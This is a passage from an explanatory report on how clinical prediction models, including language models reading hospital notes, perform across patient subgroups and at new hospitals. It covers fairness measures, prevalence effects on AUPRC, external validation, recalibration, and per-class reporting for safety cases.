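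Age may explain much of the insurance result too. The "government" insurance category in the ClinicLLM study combines Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, with Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* separated the two when testing an intensive care score that doesn't use notes. The AUROC was 0.82 for Medicaid, 0.81 for private insurance and 0.73 for Medicare. If ClinicLLM followed the same pattern, its weak result for government insurance would mostly reflect age, not poverty. The ClinicLLM study's insurance categories are too broad to show whether it did, especially since some Medicare plans count as private.

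The results by race need even more caution. Rahman and colleagues describe performance as poorer for Black patients, but the difference from White patients was only 0.01. If each group's share of the test notes matched its share of the training notes, the 95% interval for Black patients alone would be about 0.03 either way. On the same assumption, the highest and lowest results by race, 0.813 and 0.578, are based on only about ten and eight readmissions respectively, so performance for those two groups may not differ at all.

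One of the readmission rates is probably a misprint. Weighted by the number of training notes, the rates average 14.3% whether grouped by hospital, insurance, age or illness, but 15.3% when grouped by race. Changing the figure for Asian patients from 23% to 13% would remove the discrepancy.

### AUPRC in sicker patients

ClinicLLM's results by severity of chronic illness show how AUPRC can mislead when someone compares groups.

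| Chronic illness | Readmission rate | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC divided by readmission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.4% | 0.748 | 0.245 | 2.6 |
| Moderate | 20.3% | 0.669 | 0.337 | 1.7 |
| High | 27.1% | 0.614 | 0.379 | 1.4 |
| Severe | 33.0% | 0.581 | 0.433 | 1.3 |

AUPRC rises steadily as patients get sicker, but so does its chance level, which equals the readmission rate and goes from 9% to 33%. Random flagging would score 0.33 among the sickest patients, which is higher than the model's score among the healthiest. The model's AUPRC falls from 2.6 times chance among the healthiest patients to 1.3 times chance among the sickest. Rahman and colleagues interpret the rising AUPRC as a sign that the model is comparatively better at identifying true readmissions among sicker patients, even though it separates them less well from the rest, but this interpretation doesn't adjust for the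 higher readmission rate.

That ratio is an imperfect correction because its maximum is 3 when a third of patients return but almost 11 in the healthiest group. Measured as a share of the distance between chance and a perfect score, AUPRC falls only slightly, from 17% to 15%. The model doesn't improve by either calculation, and its AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, falls by 0.17.

AUROC and AUPRC also rank patient groups differently in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, which tests a model that predicts death within 14 days from health-record data at seven hospitals in the Toronto area. For a group made up mostly of palliative care patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.75 and an AUPRC of 0.63. For patients with circulatory disease, its AUROC was higher, at 0.86, but its AUPRC was much lower, at 0.38. Deaths are presumably far more common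 in the palliative group, which would explain its higher AUPRC.

The ClinicLLM study does not report recall at a threshold for any group, and the groups with the lowest AUROC do not necessarily have the lowest recall. Sicker patients generally get higher scores, so a shared threshold might flag nearly all of them, giving high recall but very low specificity. Among healthier patients, the model might flag few people and miss most of those who return, even though it ranks patients in this group more accurately.

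### Later results

Between January and April 2022, NYUTron was run live on discharge notes as doctors signed them, without affecting care. It flagged 2,692 of 3,271 readmissions, a recall of 82%, with a precision of 21%. These figures imply that it flagged about 13,100 of 29,286 discharges, or 45%. They cover the whole system, so recall may have differed for older patients or at the smallest hospital.

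The same research group trained its newer models, called Lang1, on a far larger collection of NYU Langone's notes mixed with text from the internet (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*). The one-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.765 when predicting readmission from 2024 discharge notes. This isn't directly comparable with ClinicLLM's 0.736, because discharge notes contain more information than admission notes.

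Lang1 ranked patients most accurately among those aged 10 to 15 and least accurately among those aged 85 to 90, so the difficulty with older patients remained. It did better for women than for men, and better for Brooklyn than for Queens. Among racial groups, it did best for Middle Eastern or North African patients and worst for Asian Indian patients. The paper plots these results without a table. It doesn't break them down by hospital or insurance, so it's unclear whether the newer model solved the problem at Hospital 4.

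Many patients in the 2024 data had been in hospital before, and their earlier notes were in the training data. Removing them prevents overlap between the training and test patients, and it raised AUROC slightly, to 0.770. But these returning patients were on average 13 years older than the others, and a larger share were not White (41% compared with 36%). A test on new patients only, like ClinicLLM's, therefore includes fewer of the patients whose outcomes the models predict least accurately.

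A model can also score well overall but fail in one group. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, the graph-based model HITGNN had the highest AUROC in every racial group of MIMIC-IV patients except Asian patients, for whom its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. When the models are compared on their worst racial group, the fine-tuned Llama model did best, with an AUROC of only 0.564.

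### Equal failure

Developers often summarize such differences with a fairness measure, which compares a model's behavior in two groups. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, used two common ones:

- **Statistical parity** requires the model to flag the same share of patients in both groups.
- **Equalized odds** requires recall and the false positive rate to be the same in both groups.

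They measured departures from equalized odds with the average absolute odds difference:

½ × |difference in recall| + ½ × |difference in false positive rate|

A score of zero means perfectly fair, and Model A scores zero because it flags nobody in either group. Suppose another model flags 80 of the 100 patients who die in one group and 70 of the 100 who die in the other, with false positive rates of 10% and 12%. It scores 0.06, so it counts as less fair than Model A, although patients in both groups would be far better off with it.

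Brown and colleagues gave GPT-4 coded data rather than clinical notes and asked it to predict discharge within 24 hours at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and transfer to intensive care within 24 hours for emergency patients in the MIMIC-IV dataset. They compared it with decision-tree models trained on each hospital's own data.

| | AUROC, discharge | AUROC, intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.602 |
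| Locally trained trees | 0.847 | 0.894 |

Brown and colleagues made 12 fairness comparisons between GPT-4 and the trees, using two measures, two datasets and groups defined by race, age and sex. GPT-4 was significantly fairer in all 12. But the researchers point out that this apparent fairness came with worse predictions for all the groups, so they don't treat it as a reason to use GPT-4.

The statistical tests are also weaker than they look. The researchers resampled the predictions 30 times and then seem to have compared the models as if the 30 results were independent measurements. With that method, almost any difference becomes statistically significant if enough resamples are drawn, even though the number of patients stays the same.

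*FairLLaVA* (2026) describes the same problem in models that write chest X-ray reports. Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest gaps between racial groups and between age groups, but it scored 16 for report quality, compared with 34 for the best model.

Statistical parity is also flawed because even a model that predicted every outcome correctly would fail the test when death rates differ between groups. If 8% of one group and 20% of another will die, such a model would flag 8% and 20%. Flagging equal shares would require missing some deaths in the second group or flagging some survivors in the first.

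A model can be made fairer without becoming less accurate. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) reports a prompting method that raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.873 on structured data and greatly reduced the gaps between groups, by more than 90% for sex and for some comparisons of White and Black patients. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu and colleagues found that leading language models without task-specific training were generally fairer than conventional models, and that fine-tuning sometimes widened the gaps. Some of those language models also ranked patients very well, but the best of them had flagged 75 of the 100 patients in the clinicians' review. A model that flags most people in every group will have similar recall in all of them, so some of this fairness may come from flagging too many patients.

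### Why the measures conflict

Even a good model can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness when prevalence differs between groups. For each group,

precision = prevalence × recall / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

If a model has the same recall and false positive rate in two patient groups, its precision is higher in the group where the outcome is more common, unless it produces no false positives or no true positives.

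Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, predicted which emergency patients in MIMIC-IV would be admitted, using vital signs and the words of the complaint recorded at triage. The model was a small neural network, not a language model. In the test data, 43.5% of White patients and 25.1% of Hispanic patients were admitted. The model's overall recall was 61% and its specificity 86%. If recall and specificity were the same in both groups, its predictions of admission would be correct 77% of the time for White patients and 59% for Hispanic patients.

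Calibration adds another conflict. Suppose a model estimates risk correctly for two groups of 1,000 patients each, and the hospital flags everyone with a risk of 18% or more. Group 1 is the group from the running example, and Group 2 is sicker.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 1% risk | 600 | 200 |
| Patients with a 9% risk | 206 | 300 |
| Patients with an 18% risk | 144 | 300 |
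| Patients with a 60% risk | 50 | 200 |
| Deaths | 80 | 203 |
| Patients flagged | 194 | 500 |
| Recall | 70% | 86% |
| Specificity | 85% | 59% |
| Precision | 29% | 35% |

Recall, specificity and precision all differ between the groups, even though the predicted risks are correct and the same threshold applies to everyone. Recall is higher in Group 2 because a larger share of its deaths occur among people with high risks.

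To lower Group 2's recall to 70%, the hospital would have to stop flagging about 178 of that group's 300 patients with an 18% risk, while still flagging every Group 1 patient with the same risk. Precision in Group 2 would rise to about 44%, further from Group 1's 29%. A calibrated model with one threshold won't generally give equal recall and equal precision when prevalence differs, though particular groups can match on two of these measures by coincidence.

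A single threshold on calibrated risks seems the best default for something like follow-up calls, because two patients with the same risk get the same offer. The remaining gap in recall needs explaining. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* defines fairness as similar performance for different types of patients, but argues that some differences matter more ethically than others. A model may miss more deaths in one group because those deaths were sudden, or because clinicians wrote less about those patients, which the hospital can do something about.

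A model can also be well calibrated to an unfair label. Licoppe and colleagues trained their model with and without race as an input. AUROC was practically the same, 0.839 with race and 0.838 without, but adding race lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 5.0 percentage points for Hispanic patients and 3.1 points for Black patients, and raised it by 1.9 points for White patients. If doctors admit Hispanic patients less often than White patients with the same needs, a well-calibrated model will reproduce that difference. Death is less prone to this problem than admission, because staff decide whom to admit.

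### How little a small group can show

All these comparisons need enough patients with the outcome. If a model finds 7 of 10 deaths in a group, its recall is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. The calculation, known as the Wilson interval, is

(x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

where x is the number of deaths found, n is the number of deaths and z is 1.96. Survivors don't appear in the formula, so a group of 10,000 patients with ten deaths is no more informative about recall than a group of 50 with ten deaths.

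| Deaths found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 56 of 80 | 70% | 59% to 79% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 67% to 73% |

A non-significant difference between small groups is poor evidence of fairness. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit from selected data items, not notes. Its recall was 83% for White children and 57% for Black children, with a confidence interval of 33% to 81% for Black children. The p-value for the difference was 0.07, and the paper concludes that the model was fair across demographic groups. Judging by the intervals, there were only about 50 events among White children and 16 among Black children. The gap of 26 percentage points could be due to chance, but it could also be real and serious. The analysis left out groups with fewer than ten events.

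The opposite mistake is to search many small groups and report the worst. Suppose a model's true recall is 70% everywhere and a hospital checks 20 separate groups with ten deaths each. The chance that at least one group shows a recall of 40% or less is about 62%. Lang1's list of best and worst groups could have this problem, because the groups were chosen from many age and race categories by their average results.

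Some test sets include too few patients from some racial groups to compare them. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, which used language models to classify symptoms, had one Asian and two Black participants in one of its test sets and rightly calls the comparison exploratory.

A hospital needs about 160 deaths in each patient group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% recall and 55% recall. If 8% of patients die, that means about 2,000 patients per group. Pooling several years of records helps with larger groups, but not always with the smallest. Over more than eight years, ClinicLLM's four hospitals supplied 704 training notes from Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, and only about 65 of those patients' stays were followed by a readmission.

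## Using a model at a hospital it was not trained on

External validation means testing a model on patients from an institution that supplied none of its training data. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* cites a review of 167 models for predicting self-harm and suicide, only 8% of which had undergone external validation. The models typically ranked patients less accurately in new populations.

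Three things can differ between the old hospital and the new one:

- The outcome may be more or less common.
- Staff may describe the same kind of patient in different words.
- The same words may go with a different outcome. "Seen by palliative care" is a strong sign of approaching death at a hospital that refers only dying patients, but a weaker one at a hospital that refers everyone with advanced cancer.

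These changes call for different remedies, and a drop in AUROC or AUPRC doesn't show which of them happened.

### A change in prevalence

Suppose Model B is used at another hospital, where 2% of patients die within 90 days instead of 8%, and the model's recall and specificity stay the same.

| Per 1,000 patients | Old hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 80 | 20 |
| Deaths found | 56 | 14 |
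| False alarms | 138 | 147 |
| Precision | 29% | 9% |
| Accuracy | 83.8% | 84.7% |
| Accuracy of predicting survival for everyone | 92% | 98% |
| Net benefit at 9 to 1 | +0.041 | −0.002 |

Precision falls by more than two thirds because there are fewer deaths to find and slightly more survivors to flag by mistake. Accuracy rises because it depends even more on specificity when fewer patients die, yet the flags now do slightly more harm than good. The number of flags wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it only falls from 194 to 161.

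In practice, recall and specificity seldom stay the same at a new hospital, because a hospital with fewer deaths usually has healthier patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes a way to separate the effect of different patients from a real loss of reliability. A generative model scores how closely each patient at the new hospital resembles those in the development data, and the researchers measure performance on the patients who match. They treated each of five hospitals in turn as the new one. At four of them, the ordinary comparison showed worse performance than at the development hospitals. Among matched patients, the gap remained larger at one hospital than at the others, so the prediction model may really have been less reliable there. Matching helps explain a bad result, but the hospital still has to treat the patients who don't match.

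### Differences in wording

In *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*, Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026) studied a self-harm prediction model from the Royal Melbourne Hospital. Its accuracy, measured by AUPRC, fell from 0.85 in Melbourne to 0.78 at Latrobe Regional Health, a hospital serving rural communities in the same Australian state.

The model detects whether an emergency triage note describes self-harm at the current visit, so that health authorities can count cases. It doesn't predict future self-harm, despite the paper's title. It also isn't a language model. It weights words and short phrases by how often they occur and passes the results to a set of decision trees.

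Experts labelled 1.4% of the 399,111 Melbourne notes and 1.7% of the 171,170 Latrobe notes as self-harm. The higher prevalence at Latrobe should have raised AUPRC slightly, so it doesn't explain why AUPRC fell.

The researchers then listed the words and phrases most useful for identifying self-harm at each hospital. They found 472 single words in Melbourne and 365 at Latrobe, with 213 on both lists. They also found 637 three-word phrases in Melbourne and 426 at Latrobe, but only 136 were on both lists. Notes at both hospitals included "overdose", "self harm" and "suicidal". Phrases about police involvement, such as "under section 351", were only on Latrobe's list, while "recent relationship breakdown" and "recent social stressors" were only on Melbourne's. Section 351 is the law that lets police in Victoria detain someone for a mental health assessment. Melbourne's emergency department has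 a mental health team and Latrobe's does not, which may affect what staff write down.

The self-harm notes from Latrobe and Melbourne covered much the same subjects, mostly overdoses and self-inflicted injuries. An automated analysis found no topics in Latrobe's notes that were missing from Melbourne's. Differences in wording are therefore a plausible cause of the lower AUPRC, but the study didn't test this, for example by standardizing the notes and running the model again. Differences in how the experts labelled the notes could also have contributed.

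*Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* shows how a note's wording can cause the system to miss a case of self-harm. A triage note said that a patient had "taken aloe pain killers", where "aloe" meant "a lot of". The system gave this overdose a 0.0002 probability of being self-harm, partly because the note also contained "onset", a word common in notes about ordinary illness.

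### A language model on the same kind of notes

A language model might cope better, since it can interpret an overdose described in unfamiliar words. Chen, Rajaram and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*, tested this at the same two hospitals and at Sunshine Hospital in Melbourne's western suburbs. Their system has three stages:

1. The open model gpt-oss-20b reads every note and discards those that clearly have nothing to do with self-harm. This leaves about 6% of the notes.
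2. The same model writes out the evidence in each remaining note, including the method, any injury and whether the act was intentional.
3. A logistic regression trained only on Royal Melbourne notes combines the note with the model's written evidence and gives a score.

They compared the system with a ClinicalBERT encoder fine-tuned on Royal Melbourne notes.

| | Royal Melbourne | Latrobe | Sunshine |
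|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of self-harm | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| AUPRC, three-stage system | 0.887 | 0.884 | 0.816 |
| AUPRC, fine-tuned ClinicalBERT | 0.880 | 0.856 | 0.737 |
| AUROC, three-stage system | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.985 |

The two approaches performed about equally well at the hospital that supplied the training data, but the three-stage system's performance fell less at other hospitals. It barely fell at Latrobe. At Sunshine, the system's AUPRC fell by 0.07, half as much as ClinicalBERT's.

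At the system's fixed threshold, precision was 84% at Royal Melbourne and 71% at Sunshine. Some of this fall comes from self-harm being less common at Sunshine, as the unchanged AUROC suggests. If self-harm had been as common there as at Royal Melbourne, the same recall and specificity would have given a precision of about 76%, so prevalence accounts for roughly 5 of the 13 percentage points. The rest comes from a rise in the share of patients without self-harm who were wrongly flagged, from about 0.2% to 0.4%.

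A few of those false alarms may not be errors. Chen, Rajaram and colleagues reviewed some of them and found overdoses at Sunshine that the reference labels counted as negative despite documented suicidal intent. If annotators at two hospitals apply a labelling rule differently, the same text can get different labels, and the model can score worse at one hospital even if it reads the notes equally well at both.

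### The same words with a different meaning

*Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a word whose meaning changed between hospitals. Its models labelled short passages from clinical notes as stigmatizing, privileging or neutral towards the patient, and did not predict outcomes. In obstetric notes from Mount Sinai in New York, "difficult" was neutral when it described a delivery. In a MIMIC-IV discharge summary from Boston, clinicians labelled "difficult historian", meaning a patient who gave a poor account of his illness, as stigmatizing.

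The encoder GatorTron, fine-tuned on the obstetric notes, had a macro-F1 of 0.96 on other obstetric notes but only 0.66 on MIMIC-IV. When fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV instead, it scored 0.80 on MIMIC-IV and 0.71 on the obstetric notes. The researchers conclude that medical specialty matters more than institution, because the score dropped less when the model was trained on MIMIC-IV's mixture of specialties.

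The study can't establish this because every comparison changed both the hospital and the specialty. Separating the two effects would require obstetric notes from Boston or notes from other specialties at Mount Sinai. The best evidence for the researchers' view is that many of GatorTron's errors on MIMIC-IV involved psychiatric notes, whose language was absent from the obstetric training data. The paper also overstates the contrast by giving the losses as 44% and 11%, since a fall from 0.96 to 0.66 is a loss of 31%, not 44%.

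The MIMIC-IV passages also seem to be harder to classify.

| Macro-F1 | Obstetric notes | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, fine-tuned on obstetric notes | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| GatorTron, fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Med42-8B, fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted without examples | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Llama had no task training at either hospital, but it scored 0.18 lower on MIMIC-IV than on the obstetric notes. Med42-8B also did much better on the obstetric notes than on notes from the hospital it was trained on. One likely reason is that Landi and colleagues sampled the obstetric passages at random but took five MIMIC-IV passages for each of 55 keywords, so rare keywords counted as much as common ones. More than half of GatorTron's loss of 0.30 could therefore be due to harder test passages.

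Testing a model in only one direction between two hospitals may not show how well it works in the other. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* used logistic regression on notes, codes and medications. A model trained at one Boston hospital did well at another, but training at the second and testing at the first gave significantly worse results.

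### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a model performing worse than reported in external validation involves coded data, not notes. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations.

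Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalizations. When set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, a recall of 33%. It raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total, with a precision of 12%. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

The drop should not be attributed entirely to the change of hospital, because the test also changed the outcome label. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh,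 one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

Results elsewhere were similar on average but varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 people or stays and found an AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so chance explains almost none of the variation between sites.

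Epic responded to the Michigan study by saying that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false positives (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would reduce false positives, but it can't raise recall, which was already only 33%.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, based on decision trees, that each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They compared the health systems at the score threshold that gave each one a recall of 60%.

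| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one at all four systems. On the same patients, the old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%. The new version's AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

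MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity, but Oregon had the highest precision because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The model did worst at the two systems with only large referral hospitals, where patients were more complex and more sepsis began after admission.

The 60% recall excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, because the model gives no reliable score in that hour without one. This exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, recall there was about 42%.

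Because all four systems had fine-tuned the model on their own patients, this wasn't strictly an external validation. Wong and colleagues also didn't test the model without fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from local training and how much from the new design.

Alerts remain a burden because the model updates its score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week can trigger many. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's second version had an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospitalization counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. Precision was 14.5% by hospitalization and about 4% by prediction, and the lower figure means roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

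### Language models that kept or lost their accuracy

Some language models have performed as well, or nearly as well, at a new site as at the original one. In *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*, a clinical BERT classified the reasons staff had typed for prescriptions. These entries are much shorter than clinical notes. The model was fine-tuned at three Oxford hospitals and had an average F1 of 0.97 there and 0.98 in Banbury. Banbury is near Oxford, so staff there may write in much the same way.

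*Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance* reported similar success with records of overdose deaths instead of clinical notes. A fine-tuned clinical BERT's macro-F1 fell from 0.998 to 0.966 on external data. A BERT without clinical pretraining reached only 0.723 on that data, so exposure to medical text can matter a lot when a model is used on data from a new source.

*Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* describes a BERT model that assigned injury codes to trauma patients. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 71% among 244 patients at another hospital. The error rate nearly tripled, although the paper describes the drop in accuracy as slight and as evidence of strong generalization.

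All these models identify something the text already describes. Predicting death or readmission is harder and depends more on how each hospital treats and discharges its patients. Good results on extraction tasks are therefore weak evidence that a prognostic model will work at another hospital.

### Whether prompted models travel better

A prompted model has no weights fitted to one hospital's outcomes. It can't have learned that hospital's templates as shortcuts, and it has no advantage from local training to lose at another hospital. Its performance will therefore probably change less between hospitals than that of a model trained on one hospital's outcomes.

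The self-harm study supports this. The yes-or-no answers that gpt-oss-20b gave before the logistic regression had a recall of 90% to 95% across the three hospitals, and they wrongly flagged 1.5% to 1.9% of patients without self-harm (calculated from the published figures). Precision was lowest at Sunshine only because self-harm was rarer there.

Steady performance isn't necessarily good performance, though. The table gives approximate counts for Sunshine's 2,576 self-harm visits.

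| At Sunshine Hospital | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model's own answers | 2,370 | 3,720 | 39% |
| With classifier trained at Royal Melbourne | 2,180 | 890 | 71% |
| With classifier trained at Sunshine | 1,990 | 480 | 81% |

The prompted model's own answers found about 190 more cases than the classifier from Royal Melbourne but raised about 2,830 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra case. Even at the hospital where the trained classifier did worst, it was the better choice unless missing a case was more than 15 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

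In the other comparisons, too, the clinical models did better than the general-purpose models on the new data, or about as well. GPT-4, prompted without examples, improved from 0.71 in Oxford to 0.86 in Banbury, but the fine-tuned clinical BERT scored 0.98 there. GatorTron's score fell sharply on the MIMIC-IV passages about biased language, but at 0.66 it was still above Llama's 0.60. In the overdose records, the score of a small Qwen model shown three examples fell less than the clinical BERT's, and the two ended almost equal, at 0.968 and 0.966.

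*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) reports the most direct test for outcomes such as death. The researchers took Cedar, a prompted language-model agent designed for children with diabetes, and ran it unchanged on adults in MIMIC-IV. Cedar reads several kinds of record, not just notes. When it predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, its AUROC was 0.073 lower than XGBoost's. Its AUPRC was 0.200 lower than XGBoost's and ranked eighth of nine methods. For readmission, its AUROC was 0.041 lower than the best trained model's, though no method did well. The test had only 250 patients per task, 34 of whom died in hospital. The researchers conclude that Cedar's advantage is specific to the setting it was built for.

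Tuning a prompt on one hospital's notes can also fit a system to that hospital, even though the model's weights don't change. *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (2025) applied prompts written for one Chinese hospital to 1,009 liver MRI reports from another. With the original prompts, the models Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.62 and 0.69 on the paper's credibility measure. After the researchers adapted the terminology and replaced the examples with 25 local reports, both scored about 0.77.

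A prompted model may lose less performance than a fine-tuned one when moved to a new hospital, but the fine-tuned model can still perform better there. Most of the prompted models tested on text here are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones might match fine-tuned models. Combining a general model's reading of the note with a small trained classifier has the best support so far, but the evidence is only for detecting self-harm.

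### Recalibration, thresholds and local fine-tuning

Recalibration changes the predicted risks but not the order of the patients. If only prevalence differs, one multiplication is enough:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the outcome at the new hospital / odds at the old hospital)

For Model B, the factor is (0.02/0.98) / (0.08/0.92), or 0.235. The group with a calibrated risk of 60% at the old hospital now has a risk of 26%, and the group at 18% has a risk of 5%. If the new hospital flags patients at 10% or more, it flags only the higher group, about 29 patients per 1,000, of whom seven or eight die. Net benefit rises from −0.002 to +0.005. The hospital needs only its own death rate to make this correction, not a set of labelled notes.

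The correction fails if the notes have changed too. The hospital then has to recalibrate the model on local patients with known outcomes. It can use Platt scaling, the two-number formula used for MedJev, or isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls. Chen, Rajaram and colleagues found that Platt scaling fitted at Royal Melbourne worked reasonably well at Latrobe but less well at Sunshine. Isotonic regression fitted separately at each hospital improved the predicted risks at all three.

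Moving the threshold is simpler than recalibration and can produce the same flags, though it leaves the predicted risks wrong. Neither method helps when the model ranks patients badly. A threshold low enough to catch the overdose that scored 0.0002 would also flag a great many other patients. Local fine-tuning can improve the ranking by training the model on the hospital's own wording, but it requires far more labelled data and doesn't always help much. At Sunshine, the local classifier was developed on 60,907 labelled notes, including 644 cases of self-harm, yet its AUPRC was only 0.824, compared with 0.816 for the transferred classifier. It found about 190 fewer cases than the transferred classifier and raised about 410 fewer false alarms. Because the AUPRCs are so similar, raising the transferred classifier's threshold would probably have had nearly the same effect. ClinicLLM still ranked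 patients poorly at its weakest hospital after local fine-tuning.

A hospital can also continue a model's general training on its own notes without labelling them. *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports* did this with brain-scan reports from two London hospitals. Before adaptation, models pretrained on biomedical or radiology text did better than general ones. After adaptation to one hospital's reports, these differences disappeared at both hospitals. Adding the other hospital's reports raised balanced accuracy at that hospital by only about 0.6 percentage points.

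A sensible order is to run the model on local patients without showing anyone the results, check how well it ranks them, and then recalibrate it and set a threshold. Fine-tuning is worthwhile mainly if the ranking is poor, and it doesn't remove the need for a local threshold. Every health system using the second version of Epic's model had fine-tuned it, but they still needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 to reach the same recall.

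The local test takes longer where few patients die. At a death rate of 2%, a hospital needs about 4,000 discharges to observe 80 deaths, the number in the running example, and must then wait 90 days for the last outcomes.

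## The argument for requiring per-class results before deployment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for railways and nuclear plants, and the NHS in England requires one for health software from both the manufacturer and the organization that installs it. For Model B, the claim might be that a hospital can safely use it to choose which discharged patients a nurse phones in the first week. The hospital would have to show what happens to the patients the model misses and what other work staff set aside to handle false alarms.

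Per-class reporting means publishing results separately for patients with and without the outcome, along with the counts behind them. The argument for making it a condition of deployment has five premises:

1. The harm a model does depends on its errors among patients with the minority outcome.
2. No single score determines how many of those errors it makes.
3. Hospitals don't otherwise find out.
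4. They could act on the figures if they had them.
5. A duty to report costs less than the harm it prevents.

Someone could agree that a safety case needs per-class results and still oppose a legal duty to publish them. That duty makes sense only if somebody reads the results and they aren't too expensive to produce.

### Which errors do harm

Whether a missed death counts as harm done by the model depends on how the hospital chose which patients to call before using it. Suppose nurses currently choose 194 patients to call and reach 60 of the 80 who will die. If the hospital adds Model B's flags to the nurses' list, nobody loses a call. If it replaces the list with the flags, between 4 and 24 dying patients lose a call they would have received. The exact number depends on how many of the same dying patients the nurses and the model pick, which recall doesn't measure.

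False alarms, which occur in patients without the outcome, also do harm. The harm ranges from a few minutes wasted on an unnecessary phone call to possible injury from an unnecessary course of antibiotics. The premise is therefore too narrow, because a safety case needs the errors in both classes, weighted by how harmful each is in the intended use, as in a net benefit calculation.

### What one score leaves open

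Once a reader knows that 80 of 1,000 patients died, two more numbers complete the table: the true positives and the false positives. A single score gives one equation for these two unknowns. Model B's accuracy of 83.8% means that

(true positives + 920 − false positives) / 1,000 = 0.838

so there are 82 more false positives than true positives. A model that found none of the deaths and raised 82 false alarms would have this accuracy. So would one that found all 80 deaths and raised 162 false alarms. AUROC and AUPRC leave even more open, because they don't refer to any particular threshold.

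This is arithmetic, so better language models won't change it. The missing information is also easy to supply, because a developer who has computed accuracy already has the four counts.

A reasonable objection is that the vendor's counts depend on the vendor's threshold, and the hospital may need a different one. The vendor can partly address this by giving counts at several thresholds, as shown here for Model B.

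| Flag patients with a risk of at least | Patients flagged | Deaths found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 30 of 80 | 20 | 60% |
| 10% | 194 | 56 of 80 | 138 | 29% |
| 5% | 400 | 74 of 80 | 326 | 19% |

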